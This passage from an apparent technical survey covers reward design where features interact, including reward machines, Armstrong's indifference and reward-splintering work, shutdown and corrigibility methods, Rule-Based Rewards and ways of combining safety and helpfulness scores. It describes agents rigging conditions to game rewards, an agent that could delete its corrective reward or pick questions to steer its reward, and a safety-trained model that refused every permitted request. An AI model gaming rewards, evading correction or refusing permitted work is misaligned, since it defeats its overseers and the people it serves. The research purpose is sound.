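The matching question about the lamp, with the robot idle, gives p − 2(1 − p) = 0, so p is again 2/3. The answers are the same even though the vacuuming penalty is twice the lamp penalty, because each answer only places an outcome between the best and worst of its own term. To put the terms on one scale, the interviewer has to ask about complete outcomes, but only the best and worst for each term. Braziunas and Boutilier tried the approach on a problem with 26 variables and found it fast enough to use interactively.

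Gonzales and Perny avoid gambles by fixing the shared feature, which leaves an additive utility over the rest, and looking for trades of equal value. With someone asleep, a person might find 45 decibels in the dark as bad as 40 decibels with the lamp on, and 49 in the dark as bad as 45 with it on. The increases from 40 to 45 and from 45 to 49 are then each as bad as turning on the lamp. The interviewer repeats this with everyone awake, asks further questions to match the two scales, and moves on to the next group of features. The method needs features with many intermediate values, so it suits decibels better than yes-or-no features.

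### When the trade-off depends on the level reached

Sometimes the condition is how well an option scores. Labreuche and Grabisch describe an engineer choosing a design for an embedded computer system based on two attributes, such as weight and response time. Each attribute has a "must have", a "should have" and a "nice to have" level. A design that misses either "must have" level is unacceptable. Between "must have" and "should have", the engineer looks mainly at the worse attribute. Between "should have" and "nice to have", one attribute can make up for the other. Above "nice to have", the better attribute counts most.

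A standard tool for criteria that interact is the Choquet integral. It gives a weight μ to every group of criteria, from 0 for the empty group to 1 for all of them together. To score an option, sort its scores from lowest to highest, count the lowest in full, and multiply each further rise by the weight of the group of criteria that reach it. For two criteria this comes to

C = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × μ(the criterion with the higher score)

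An option with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 gets the following totals:

| μ for a single criterion | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | The worse score decides alone |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | The worse score counts most |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | A plain average |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | The better score counts most |

The engineer wants each of the four rows to apply in a different range. A Choquet integral has only one set of weights, so setting μ to 0 to enforce the "must have" level makes the overall score equal the worse score everywhere, even among excellent designs.

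A specialised GAI model can represent the engineer's preferences by storing a value for each combination of levels and interpolating between these values. In Labreuche and Grabisch's example, raising one attribute from "must have" to "should have" adds 0.1, while raising both adds 0.4, so improving only one is worth little. From "should have" to "nice to have", the separate improvements add 0.2 and 0.1, and making both adds their sum, 0.3. From "nice to have" to the best possible value, each improvement adds 0.15, but making both adds only 0.2.

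An extended Choquet integral with several levels can also fit this example. Its drawback is that the strategies in neighbouring ranges are not fully independent, a problem Labreuche and Grabisch call contamination. The GAI model avoids this problem. Both models need many numbers. With five levels per attribute, twenty attributes and a table for every pair, the tables have 4,750 entries in total. Labreuche and Grabisch suggest asking people only about balanced options, whose attributes all fall in the same range, and filling in the remaining entries cautiously.

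### Conditions on the past

Suppose the robot may vacuum until someone tells it to stop, and the penalty applies only after that warning. As with the second dose of medicine, no product of current features can express this penalty, so the designer has to add a memory bit w, which becomes 1 when a warning arrives. The reward is then R = 2x − 6xw, where the penalty is again an ordinary product of features.

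A reward machine can keep this memory. Besides its internal states and the rule for moving between them, it has a starting state and a rule for the reward in each state. Two states are enough here:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | Robot vacuums | 2 | Not warned |
| Not warned | Someone gives a warning | 0 | Warned |
| Warned | Robot vacuums | -4 | Warned |
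| Warned | Someone lifts the warning | 0 | Not warned |

Idling earns 0 in both states and changes nothing. If the robot vacuums, receives a warning, vacuums again, has the warning lifted and vacuums once more, its rewards are 2, 0, −4, 0 and 2.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the warning arrives while the robot is vacuuming. In the general definition in *Reward Machines*, the reward for a step depends on the machine's state before the step, so the robot would still earn 2 for that step. *RM-VLM* (2026), which turns task descriptions in ordinary language into reward machines, instead attaches each reward to a move from one machine state to another. The table above would need more states under that definition, because vacuuming and idling both leave the machine's state unchanged.

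The agent must also be able to see the machine's state. A robot that can't tell whether it has had a warning can only respond to the average of the two cases, as it would under the additive reward. When the robot can see the state, the machine can also speed up learning. The training program knows the rule for both states, so each time the robot vacuums, the program can calculate the rewards for "warned" and "not warned" and use both to train the robot.

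The number of memory states can grow quickly, as the number of product features does. A penalty that starts after the third warning needs four states, and remembering whether a warning has been given for each of ten rooms needs 1,024. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with a language for monitoring running programs, which allows unlimited counting and conditions with parameters.

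### When the agent can change the condition

The vacuuming robot described earlier can gain by waking the sleeper. If the person would otherwise sleep through an eight-hour night, a robot that idles earns 0, while one that vacuums all night and wakes the person in the first hour earns −4 + 7 × 2 = 10.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that gives "18 and over" wristbands to guests at the entrance and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are old enough, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 whenever it asks for identification. Staff check 1% of the guests it doesn't ask, and the robot loses 1 if they find it made the wrong decision. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

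Each reward works on its own. With only the entrance reward, the robot gives wristbands to guests who look old enough, and with only the bar reward, it serves guests who have wristbands. When the two are added together, it gives everyone a wristband, because that earns 0.99 per guest and judging by looks earns only 149/300, or about 0.50. More staff checks would help, but by the same arithmetic they would have to cover more than 75% of guests before judging by looks earned more.

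Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. Having a wristband is riggable, but being 18 is not. The same problem arises when a rule has exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses a version of Pac-Man in which the agent may eat a ghost only in self-defence, when the ghost is orange and next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they could go outside. Someone who already had a dog could use the same exception without avoiding the rule, so the current state alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent is avoiding it.

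For the sleeping household, the simplest fix is to record who is asleep at the start of the night and base the penalty on that record. The robot then gains nothing by waking someone. But the record goes out of date. If a recorded sleeper gets up early, the robot stays idle for no reason, and the penalty doesn't protect anyone who goes to bed later.

In a more flexible version, the condition depends on whether the person would be asleep now if the robot had followed some default policy, such as staying idle. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual. At the venue, their default is to ask every guest for identification. Following this policy would be a poor choice because each request reduces the reward by 1, but the robot only uses it to define the condition. A guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked only if they are old enough, which the robot can't influence.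 The method needs a model that can predict what would have happened under the default policy. It also doesn't suit a condition that is meant to give people real control, such as a stop button, because the reward would depend on whether the button would have been pressed under the default policy, even if someone has actually pressed it.

For that case they propose a causal counterfactual, which bases the reward on events outside the agent's influence that the agent can't tell apart from the condition. At the venue, the robot would gain 1 for serving an adult and lose 1 for serving a minor, but only if staff had checked the guest. The robot cannot rule out a check on any guest it serves, so it does best by serving only those it believes are adults.

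The designer can also penalize the change itself. A fixed penalty for waking someone is easy to add but hard to set. A penalty of 12 deters the robot from waking the person by vacuuming, which would have earned 10. But the robot might instead spend the first hour waking the person by quietly opening the curtains, which has no penalty of its own. It could then earn 14 for seven hours of vacuuming, for a net reward of 2 after the penalty for waking the person.

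Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward calculates the price from what the agent stands to gain. When the condition changes, the agent receives the value it could have expected without the change, minus the value it now expects. Here that is 0 − 14 = −14. The table compares these fixes for a robot that wakes the person in the first hour and vacuums for the other seven:

| Fix | Wakes them by vacuuming | Wakes them with the curtains |
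|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 |
| Fee of 12 for waking someone | -2 | 2 |
| Corrective reward | -4 | 0 |
| Condition fixed at the start of the night | -32 | -28 |

The corrective reward only makes the robot indifferent to opening the curtains, because idling all night also earns 0. If waking people is bad in itself, the designer has to add a separate penalty for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing.

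*Human Control* (2023) reviews such methods for shutdown instructions. They remove an agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but the basic version doesn't give the agent a reason to prepare to follow one. A later version, causal indifference, provides that reason but still gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a related idea to updates of an AI system's goal. It lets the system reject each update without penalty. Whether the system accepts or rejects, it gets the reward it would have received for rejecting, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

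### When to refine and when to stop

The clearest sign that the features are too coarse is a pair of cases with identical features but different right answers. One example is a light turned off to save energy and a light turned off for a baby outside the picture. No function of those features can separate the two cases, so adding products of features doesn't help, and the designer needs a new measurement. A nonzero mixed second difference is easier to fix because the features already separate the cases, so adding a product is enough.

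Weights that change from one dataset to another are another sign of a missing feature. The best additive fit, for example, gave vacuuming a positive value in some homes and a negative one in others, depending on how much people slept. With the product feature included, the weights are 2 and −6 in every home, as long as the data contain some vacuuming beside sleepers. Weights can also be unstable because two features almost always occur together, so the data can't show which of them matters. In that case the designer needs examples that separate the two, since adding another feature would make the weights even harder to determine.

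A feature can also stop tracking what it stood for, which leads to a problem Stuart Armstrong calls reward splintering. In one example from *Reward splintering for AI design*, people click a button to say whether an interaction made them happy, and during training the clicks match their smiles almost perfectly. Later, some people leave smiling without clicking, and some bored people click at random. A reward for clicks and a reward for smiles fit the training data equally well, but they now lead to different behaviour.

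A problem similar to that of conditional penalties arises when an AI system works as both a police officer and a social worker, with one reward for enforcing the law and another for making people happy. No training case involves both rewards, so the data doesn't show how to combine them when they conflict. The home robot with a lock on its dock had the same gap in its data, since it had never vacuumed while someone slept.

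Armstrong's test for splintering keeps several rewards that fit the known data and gives each a weight. It compares the weighted average of what the agent could earn by maximising each reward separately with what it could earn by maximising their weighted mix. The robot with the lock might have two equally weighted candidate rewards, one giving 2 for vacuuming beside a sleeper and the other giving −4. Maximising each separately, the robot would vacuum for 2 under the first and idle for 0 under the second, an average of 1. The mix gives −1 for vacuuming, so the robot does best by idling for 0, and the gap is 1. When everyone is awake, both candidates give 2 for vacuuming and there is no gap. When the gap is large, the agent should act cautiously, for instance by going with the lower reward, or ask a person about that case. Armstrong adds that an agent able to predict the answers could choose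 its questions to get the reward it wants, which would make the reward riggable.

Adding features too freely also leads to false findings and makes the reward harder to check. In 10,000 judgements with twenty independent features, each present a tenth of the time, a given pair occurs together about 100 times and a given triple about 10 times. If a designer tests all 1,140 triples at the usual 5% significance level, about 57 will appear to matter by chance. Checking that none of the twenty features ever lowers a reward that is supposed to rise with all of them would take 10,485,760 comparisons. Grabisch and Labreuche's result on pairs reduces the growth in the number of such checks from exponential to quadratic, but only for rewards without reversals.

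Very fine features also generalise badly. Suppose a designer gives every full combination its own indicator, and the data contain no case of vacuuming beside a sleeper while it rains. The indicator for that combination keeps its starting weight, typically zero, so the robot gets no penalty for vacuuming beside a sleeper when it rains. The single product "vacuuming and asleep" applies the −6 in any weather. It is safer to use the product with the fewest features that captures the condition, adding a third feature only when there is evidence that it changes the penalty, as there is for the bedroom door.

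## Learning the condition from human judgements

Designers who cannot write down a condition can instead fit a reward to people's behaviour or judgements, but the fitted reward may still miss the condition. A weighted sum of separate features cannot represent it, however much data the designer collects. A neural network can represent it, but may not learn it if the data contain too few cases where the condition holds or too few where it doesn't.

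The mixed second difference shows whether a fitted reward contains the condition. For the home robot, it should be −6. A fitted reward that gives 0 lacks the condition, and one that gives −1 has too weak a version of it. The calculation also works for a language reward model, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward. Researchers record what people did, and a program looks for a reward that would make this behaviour likely. In the most common version, the probability of a path τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

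P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

If one path has a total reward 1 higher than another, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to take it.

Early methods used a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights until the predicted paths contained as much of each feature, on average, as the recorded paths. These averages don't include information about which features occurred together. Suppose a household vacuums half the time and someone there is asleep half the time. The averages are the same whether the household vacuums only while that person is awake or only while they are asleep, so these methods fit the same weights to both cases.

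*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, which can represent any interaction if it is large enough. On Objectworld, the grid with coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations to do as well as a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that becomes slow as the data grow.

In the version of Objectworld that Rusu and colleagues used, a cell has a reward of −1 if it is within three cells of the first colour, +1 if it is also within two cells of the second, and 0 otherwise. The mixed second difference is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2. The program has to learn this rule from demonstrations in which 30% of the actions are random, using the distances to the nearest object of each colour, including colours that don't affect the reward.

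They compared a weighted sum and a neural network with a new kind of reward, based on distance. The program learns one ideal point θ in the space of features, and the reward falls as the features φ get further from it:

R = −½ · distance(φ, θ)²

With ordinary distance, this is a sum of one squared term per feature, so it is additive. Distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance, does not split up in this way. For two features and an ideal point at zero, the rewards are:

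| Features | Ordinary distance | Hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | -0.50 | -0.39 |
| (1, 1) | -1.00 | -0.66 |
| Mixed second difference | 0 | 0.12 |

On a 32-by-32 grid with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards led to better policies than the weighted sum, the ordinary distance and the neural network. They also did better on new grids with the objects in other places.

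Rusu and colleagues then fitted the same kinds of reward to 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They used 18 walks for fitting, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The features were the visitor's position and distance from each exhibit. A hyperbolic reward predicted the test walks best.

They looked for interactions by varying the distances to two exhibits, holding everything else at its median, and subtracting the best additive approximation from the fitted reward. Only the hyperbolic rewards left a residual. The neural network's reward was close to additive, although its 1,601 parameters allowed it to represent an interaction.

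This doesn't show that the network missed something real. A hyperbolic reward contains interactions regardless of the data, as the table shows for an ideal point that was not fitted at all. The reward's 15 parameters also jointly determine the interactions for all 78 pairs of exhibits, so the program cannot fit each pair separately.

Rusu and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on the fitted reward. For each pair of exhibits, they measured whether visitors who went close to one also tended to go close to the other. Across the 78 pairs, this measure had a correlation of 0.52 with the interactions in the best hyperbolic reward (p = 0.003, after correcting for the pairs sharing 13 exhibits). For the neural network, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.08).

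The evidence is still weak. It comes from 26 visitors, only four of whom were used to test the predictions, and the correction does not account for each visitor contributing to many pairs. People who approach both exhibits may just like ceramics, in which case the value of each exhibit does not depend on the other. The network had 18 walks to learn from, which may have been too few to detect an interaction, if there was one.

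### Asking people about the condition directly

Behaviour reveals a condition only indirectly, so Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask people about it. They keep the weighted sum but first adjust each feature to its context:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + … , where φ′ᵢ(s) depends on φᵢ(s) and on the rest of the state s

They call φ′ᵢ a calibrated feature. For the home robot, a calibrated noise feature would be 1 for vacuuming beside a sleeper and 0 otherwise, so that R = 2x − 6φ′. It serves the same purpose as a product feature, but a small neural network learns it from people's answers, and the designer doesn't have to say which parts of the state matter.

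People compare two scenes on one feature at a time, for example by choosing the scene in which the robot better respects the distance from the stove. They can also answer that the scenes are equal, which shows where the feature stops mattering. If the stove is off in both scenes and the robot is near it in only one, "equal" means that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Answers to ordinary preference questions then set the weights θ.

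The experiments used a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove and near a laptop or a person. Each task had three features. The rival method learned a shared set of features from preferences from up to 50 simulated training tasks, and both methods got the same number of questions at this stage. When only one feature depended on context, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 preference questions and needed a tenth as many to reach the same accuracy. The advantage shrank when all three features depended on context.

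The set-up favoured the method somewhat. The simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. When only one feature depended on context, the method was also given that feature's identity.

Some of the learned features were wrong at the extremes of the condition. The stove feature still varied with distance when the stove was off, and the laptop feature was low almost everywhere when the cup was full. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing scenes at random, which can result in very few questions about important cases.

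Twelve people also tested the method by answering 100 questions about each of two features. They rated the calibrated features above the uncalibrated ones after only 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off after about 50. Seven participants broadly shared a preference about the stove, and the other five each had their own variant. For distance from a person, six agreed and six differed. A single condition fitted to everyone's answers would therefore not suit many of them.

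### Rule-Based Rewards

Sometimes the condition is already in a written policy, but checking whether a response follows the policy takes judgement. In 2024, Mu and colleagues built OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards for this situation.

The method starts with 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate answer". A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" is used as a feature. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader agreed with these labels 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

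They then combine the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To get the probability of a class, they multiply the probabilities of its propositions, then rescale so that the five class probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying makes the credit for each property depend on the others. For example, suppose an ideal refusal needs an apology (0.90), a statement that the model can't help (0.95) and no judgmental language (0.98). The product is 0.84. If the probability of an apology falls to 0.05, the product drops to 0.05, even though the other two probabilities are the same.

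The feature lists for the three kinds of request combine these five classes with different propositions:

| Response type | Propositions | Classes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Decline with sympathy | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Comply | 13 | 5 | 18 |

The total reward for a response c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model that developers trained only on helpfulness.

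This looks additive, but the condition is inside the features. A complete answer counts towards "ideal" when the model should comply and towards "unacceptable" when it should refuse, so the same feature can reward opposite behaviour on different prompts. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed content. With those weights and a simplified version of the rules, the four cases are:

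| | Model should comply | Model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | -1/3 | 1 |
| Complies | 1 | -1 |

The mixed second difference is −1 − 1 − 1 − 1/3, or about −3.3.

The sum doesn't have to learn the condition, since a separate step has already classified the prompt. Errors in that step matter a great deal, because the reward favours refusing a harmless prompt that gets the wrong label. OpenAI labelled prompts automatically, and human labellers agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the "refuse outright" labels and 96% of the "decline with sympathy" labels.

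To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with disallowed content. The program then minimises the hinge loss over pairs of responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model gives a disallowed answer 3 and a refusal 1, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 3 to bring the loss to zero. The fit includes the helpfulness score because a penalty that looks large on its own might be too small to do this.

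Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how often a flawed response scored above the ideal one, using responses they had kept out of the fit. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for outright refusals, 0.5% for sympathetic refusals and 1.5% for compliance. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5%, 23% and 33%. A developer who finds high error rates at this stage can add features or try a non-linear formula without first doing a full training run.

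In the human evaluation after training, the results were:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model must do well on both to score highly. The model with Rule-Based Rewards leads the helpfulness-only model by 1.3, which is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The difference was much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the helpfulness-only model gave safe responses 69% of the time and the model with Rule-Based Rewards 96%. The researchers measured this with their own propositions, but two other safety classifiers put the models in the same order.

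### Collecting comparisons on both sides of the condition

The human safety data in that table had already needed correction. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on such data had a perfect safety score but refused every permitted request in their test set.

They traced the problem to the comparisons. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses, but hadn't specified how many permitted prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusals as bad ones. On permitted prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of its training data, but that was enough to ruin the model.

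To fix it, they took every permitted prompt and replaced one of the flawed responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human-data model in the table was trained on the repaired data, and it still refused about 15% of permitted requests.

The reward model read the prompt and the response together, so it was able to represent the condition. The comparisons didn't teach it. Let a be the reward gap between refusing and answering on dangerous prompts, and b the same gap on permitted prompts:

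a = r(dangerous, refusal) − r(dangerous, answer)

b = r(permitted, refusal) − r(permitted, answer)

The condition is the difference a − b. Comparisons on dangerous prompts provide evidence about a but not about b. If no annotator compares a refusal with an answer on a permitted prompt, every value of b fits the data equally well. The fitted value then depends on how the network generalises, and a network trained mostly on good refusals is likely to score refusals highly on all prompts. In the extreme case, if refusals win three comparisons out of four, a model that ignores the prompt would fit a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of refusing on every prompt.

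So the data need comparisons between the same kinds of response both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. A few examples on the rarer side are not enough, because that side limits the precision of the whole estimate. Suppose people compare vacuuming with idling, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the home robot's true rewards. With n comparisons and a probability p of preferring vacuuming, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). Combining both sides gives:

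| Comparisons while everyone is awake | Comparisons while someone is asleep | Standard error of the mixed second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.36 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.75 |

Adding 9,000 comparisons from waking hours to the second row makes almost no difference. The sleeping cases are also harder to learn from because 98% of the answers are the same, and near-unanimous answers give little information about how strong a preference is.

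In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use the term latent positivity for the general requirement that every combination of the prompt's features with the features of the two responses has some chance of appearing in the data. For example, if prompts about work nearly always get formal answers, the data cannot separate the effect of topic from that of tone.

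They also point out that the choice of judges matters. When users write their own prompts and then rate the answers, medical experts will ask most of the specialised questions and may like answers full of jargon. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score jargon highly on specialised prompts. The reward for jargon would then appear to depend on the prompt, though it may come from a difference between experts and other users. Assigning prompts to judges at random avoids this confusion.

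### Weights that depend on the prompt

A developer may have separate scores for helpfulness, safety and other qualities, but no written rule for how much each should count on a given prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, train a network to choose the weights. Their reward model, ArmoRM, gives each response 19 scores and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt:

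R(x, y) = g₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y)

The weights g are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call the part that produces them a gating network, although it adjusts the weights gradually rather than switching scores on and off.

Here is how it could handle a detailed answer and an overview, with two scores and made-up numbers. The weights are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety on a harmless prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 on a dangerous one:

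| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total on a harmless prompt | Total on a dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Overview | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The choice reverses although the scores stay the same, but only because the two scores rank the responses differently. If the weights can't be negative, a response that is higher on every score wins on every prompt. The weights also depend on the prompt alone, so they can't express a rule such as "count style only if the answer is correct". Expressing that requires either a score that already includes the rule or a fixed rule for combining the scores.

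Wang and colleagues first fit the 19 scores to ratings from eight datasets. They then freeze everything except the gating network and train it on pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody labels the correct weights, so the network learns them from people's preferences between responses. Like any other reward model, it therefore needs comparisons that cover the relevant cases. If no comparison on a dangerous prompt involves a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, nothing in the data trains the network to raise the safety weight for such prompts.

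Most of the 19 scores also favoured long responses, and no choice of non-negative weights could cancel this bias. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but length could still raise a score on some kinds of prompt and lower it on others.

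ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. On safety, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 87.8. But the published comparison doesn't include a version that combines the 19 scores with fixed weights, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the weights to the prompt. RewardBench has also turned out to be fairly easy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*, a successor with new prompts.

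Weights that vary make a reward model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, usually looks for a single direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to higher reward. ArmoRM has no single direction, because the direction changes with the prompt. For overall summaries, the library uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which leaves out the condition because it gives every score the same weight on every prompt.

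*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) applies the same idea to the policy by blending the parameters of several language models in proportions that depend on the prompt. The paper includes a proof that this can reach combinations of rewards that no fixed blend can, since safe prompts leave room for more helpfulness and risky ones call for more harmlessness. The proof shows only what such a system can represent and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right proportions.

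Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, include the interaction explicitly in the formula. Their reward model measures a response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it is a refusal. It adds these features to a score for the text and also multiplies them by the network's representation of the prompt and response. Their best model ranked 83% of comparisons correctly, up from 72%. They tested each feature separately but never removed the multiplication, so the gain may have come from the extra features alone. The refusal feature helped least, raising accuracy only to 74%, as one would expect if the model had learned mainly the average effect of a property that is good on some prompts and bad on others.

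Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, did compare adaptive rules with fixed ones. They wrote a pool of 100 safety rules and trained a small model to pick five for each prompt and pair of responses. It favours rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. A larger model then scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. Li and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons labelled in this way to train an existing reward model further, and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench:

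| Rules behind the labels | Overall safety score | Accuracy on prompts the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.7 | 96.4 |
| The same five rules every time | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules each time | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 95.6 |
| Five rules chosen for each case | 95.1 | 93.2 |

Choosing the rules case by case gave the best overall score and the worst accuracy on harmless prompts. Compared with no further training, the model got about 26 more comparisons right on prompts it should refuse and 8 fewer on prompts it should answer. The overall score still rose, partly because the test has 490 prompts the model should refuse and 250 it should answer.

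Accuracy on prompts the model should answer also fell when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 human comparisons, from 94.0% with the original human labels to 89.6% with theirs. One possible reason is that all 100 rules are about safety, so a helpful answer to a harmless question may earn little credit for being helpful.

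## Combining a safety score and a helpfulness score for each response

A developer with separate helpfulness and safety scores can combine them into one number with a fixed rule. Researchers call this scalarisation. The rule determines how much an answer's helpfulness can offset its danger. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, such a rule can make the credit for helpfulness depend on whether that same answer is safe.

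### Four responses to one request

Suppose someone asks about a dual-use subject, where the same information can serve research or do damage. The model writes four responses, and two scorers rate each one from 0 to 1:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Borderline answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |

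The developer wants the partial answer, which explains the principles and leaves out the dangerous details. Four common rules for combining the scores are:

- Weighted sum: w·h + (1 − w)·s
- Switch: s if the prompt has a safety tag or if s is below 0.15, otherwise h
- Product: h·s
- Minimum: the lower of h and s

They give these totals:

| Response | Sum, 0.5/0.5 | Sum, 0.8/0.2 | Switch, untagged prompt | Switch, tagged prompt | Product | Minimum |
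|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.775 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Borderline answer | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The partial answer scores highest under the equally weighted sum and the product. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the sum ranks the harmful answer first. The switch ranks the borderline answer first if the prompt has no tag and the bare refusal first if it has one. The minimum gives the partial and borderline answers the same score. The product and the minimum both give the bare refusal and the harmful answer a score of 0.1.

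Depending on the weight given to helpfulness, a weighted sum can rank any of the four responses first. The refusal ranks first when that weight is below 0.09, the partial answer between 0.09 and 0.64, the borderline answer between 0.64 and 0.71, and the harmful answer above 0.71. A weight in the middle works here, but the same weight has to work for every prompt. If the model had written only the harmful answer and the refusal, equal weights would have tied them at 0.55, and a safety score of 0.12 would have put the harmful answer ahead.

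When both scores are either 0 or 1, the mixed second difference is 0 for any weighted sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for both the product and the minimum. A weighted sum therefore gives the same credit for helpfulness whether or not the response is safe, while the product and the minimum give that credit only if it is safe. These two rules differ only in how they treat scores between 0 and 1.

### Switching between the two scores

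Meta trained its 2023 chat models with the switch in the table. The reward was the safety score alone if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses were above it. At those rates, if the model gave 100 unsafe responses to untagged prompts, the switch would catch 55 of them, along with about 7 acceptable responses. The other 45 unsafe responses would receive their full helpfulness score.

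The reward also jumps at the threshold. A response with a helpfulness of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.80 if its safety score is 0.16. Further gains in safety add no reward, which is why the borderline answer wins. An unhelpful response can even lose reward by becoming safer. If its helpfulness is 0.05, the same increase in safety lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

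Some later systems switch on the prompt alone. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones. A moderation system rates the answer's harmfulness on several topics, and the safety reward depends on the highest rating, m:

safety reward = 1 if m is below 0.1, otherwise 1 − m

If harmfulness is 1 − s, the partial answer has a harmfulness of 0.05 and the refusal 0, so both earn a reward of 1 on a harmful prompt. The threshold removes the refusal's small advantage, but the partial answer earns no extra reward for being more useful. Kim and colleagues report that the two separate rewards balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than a single preference model for all prompts did.

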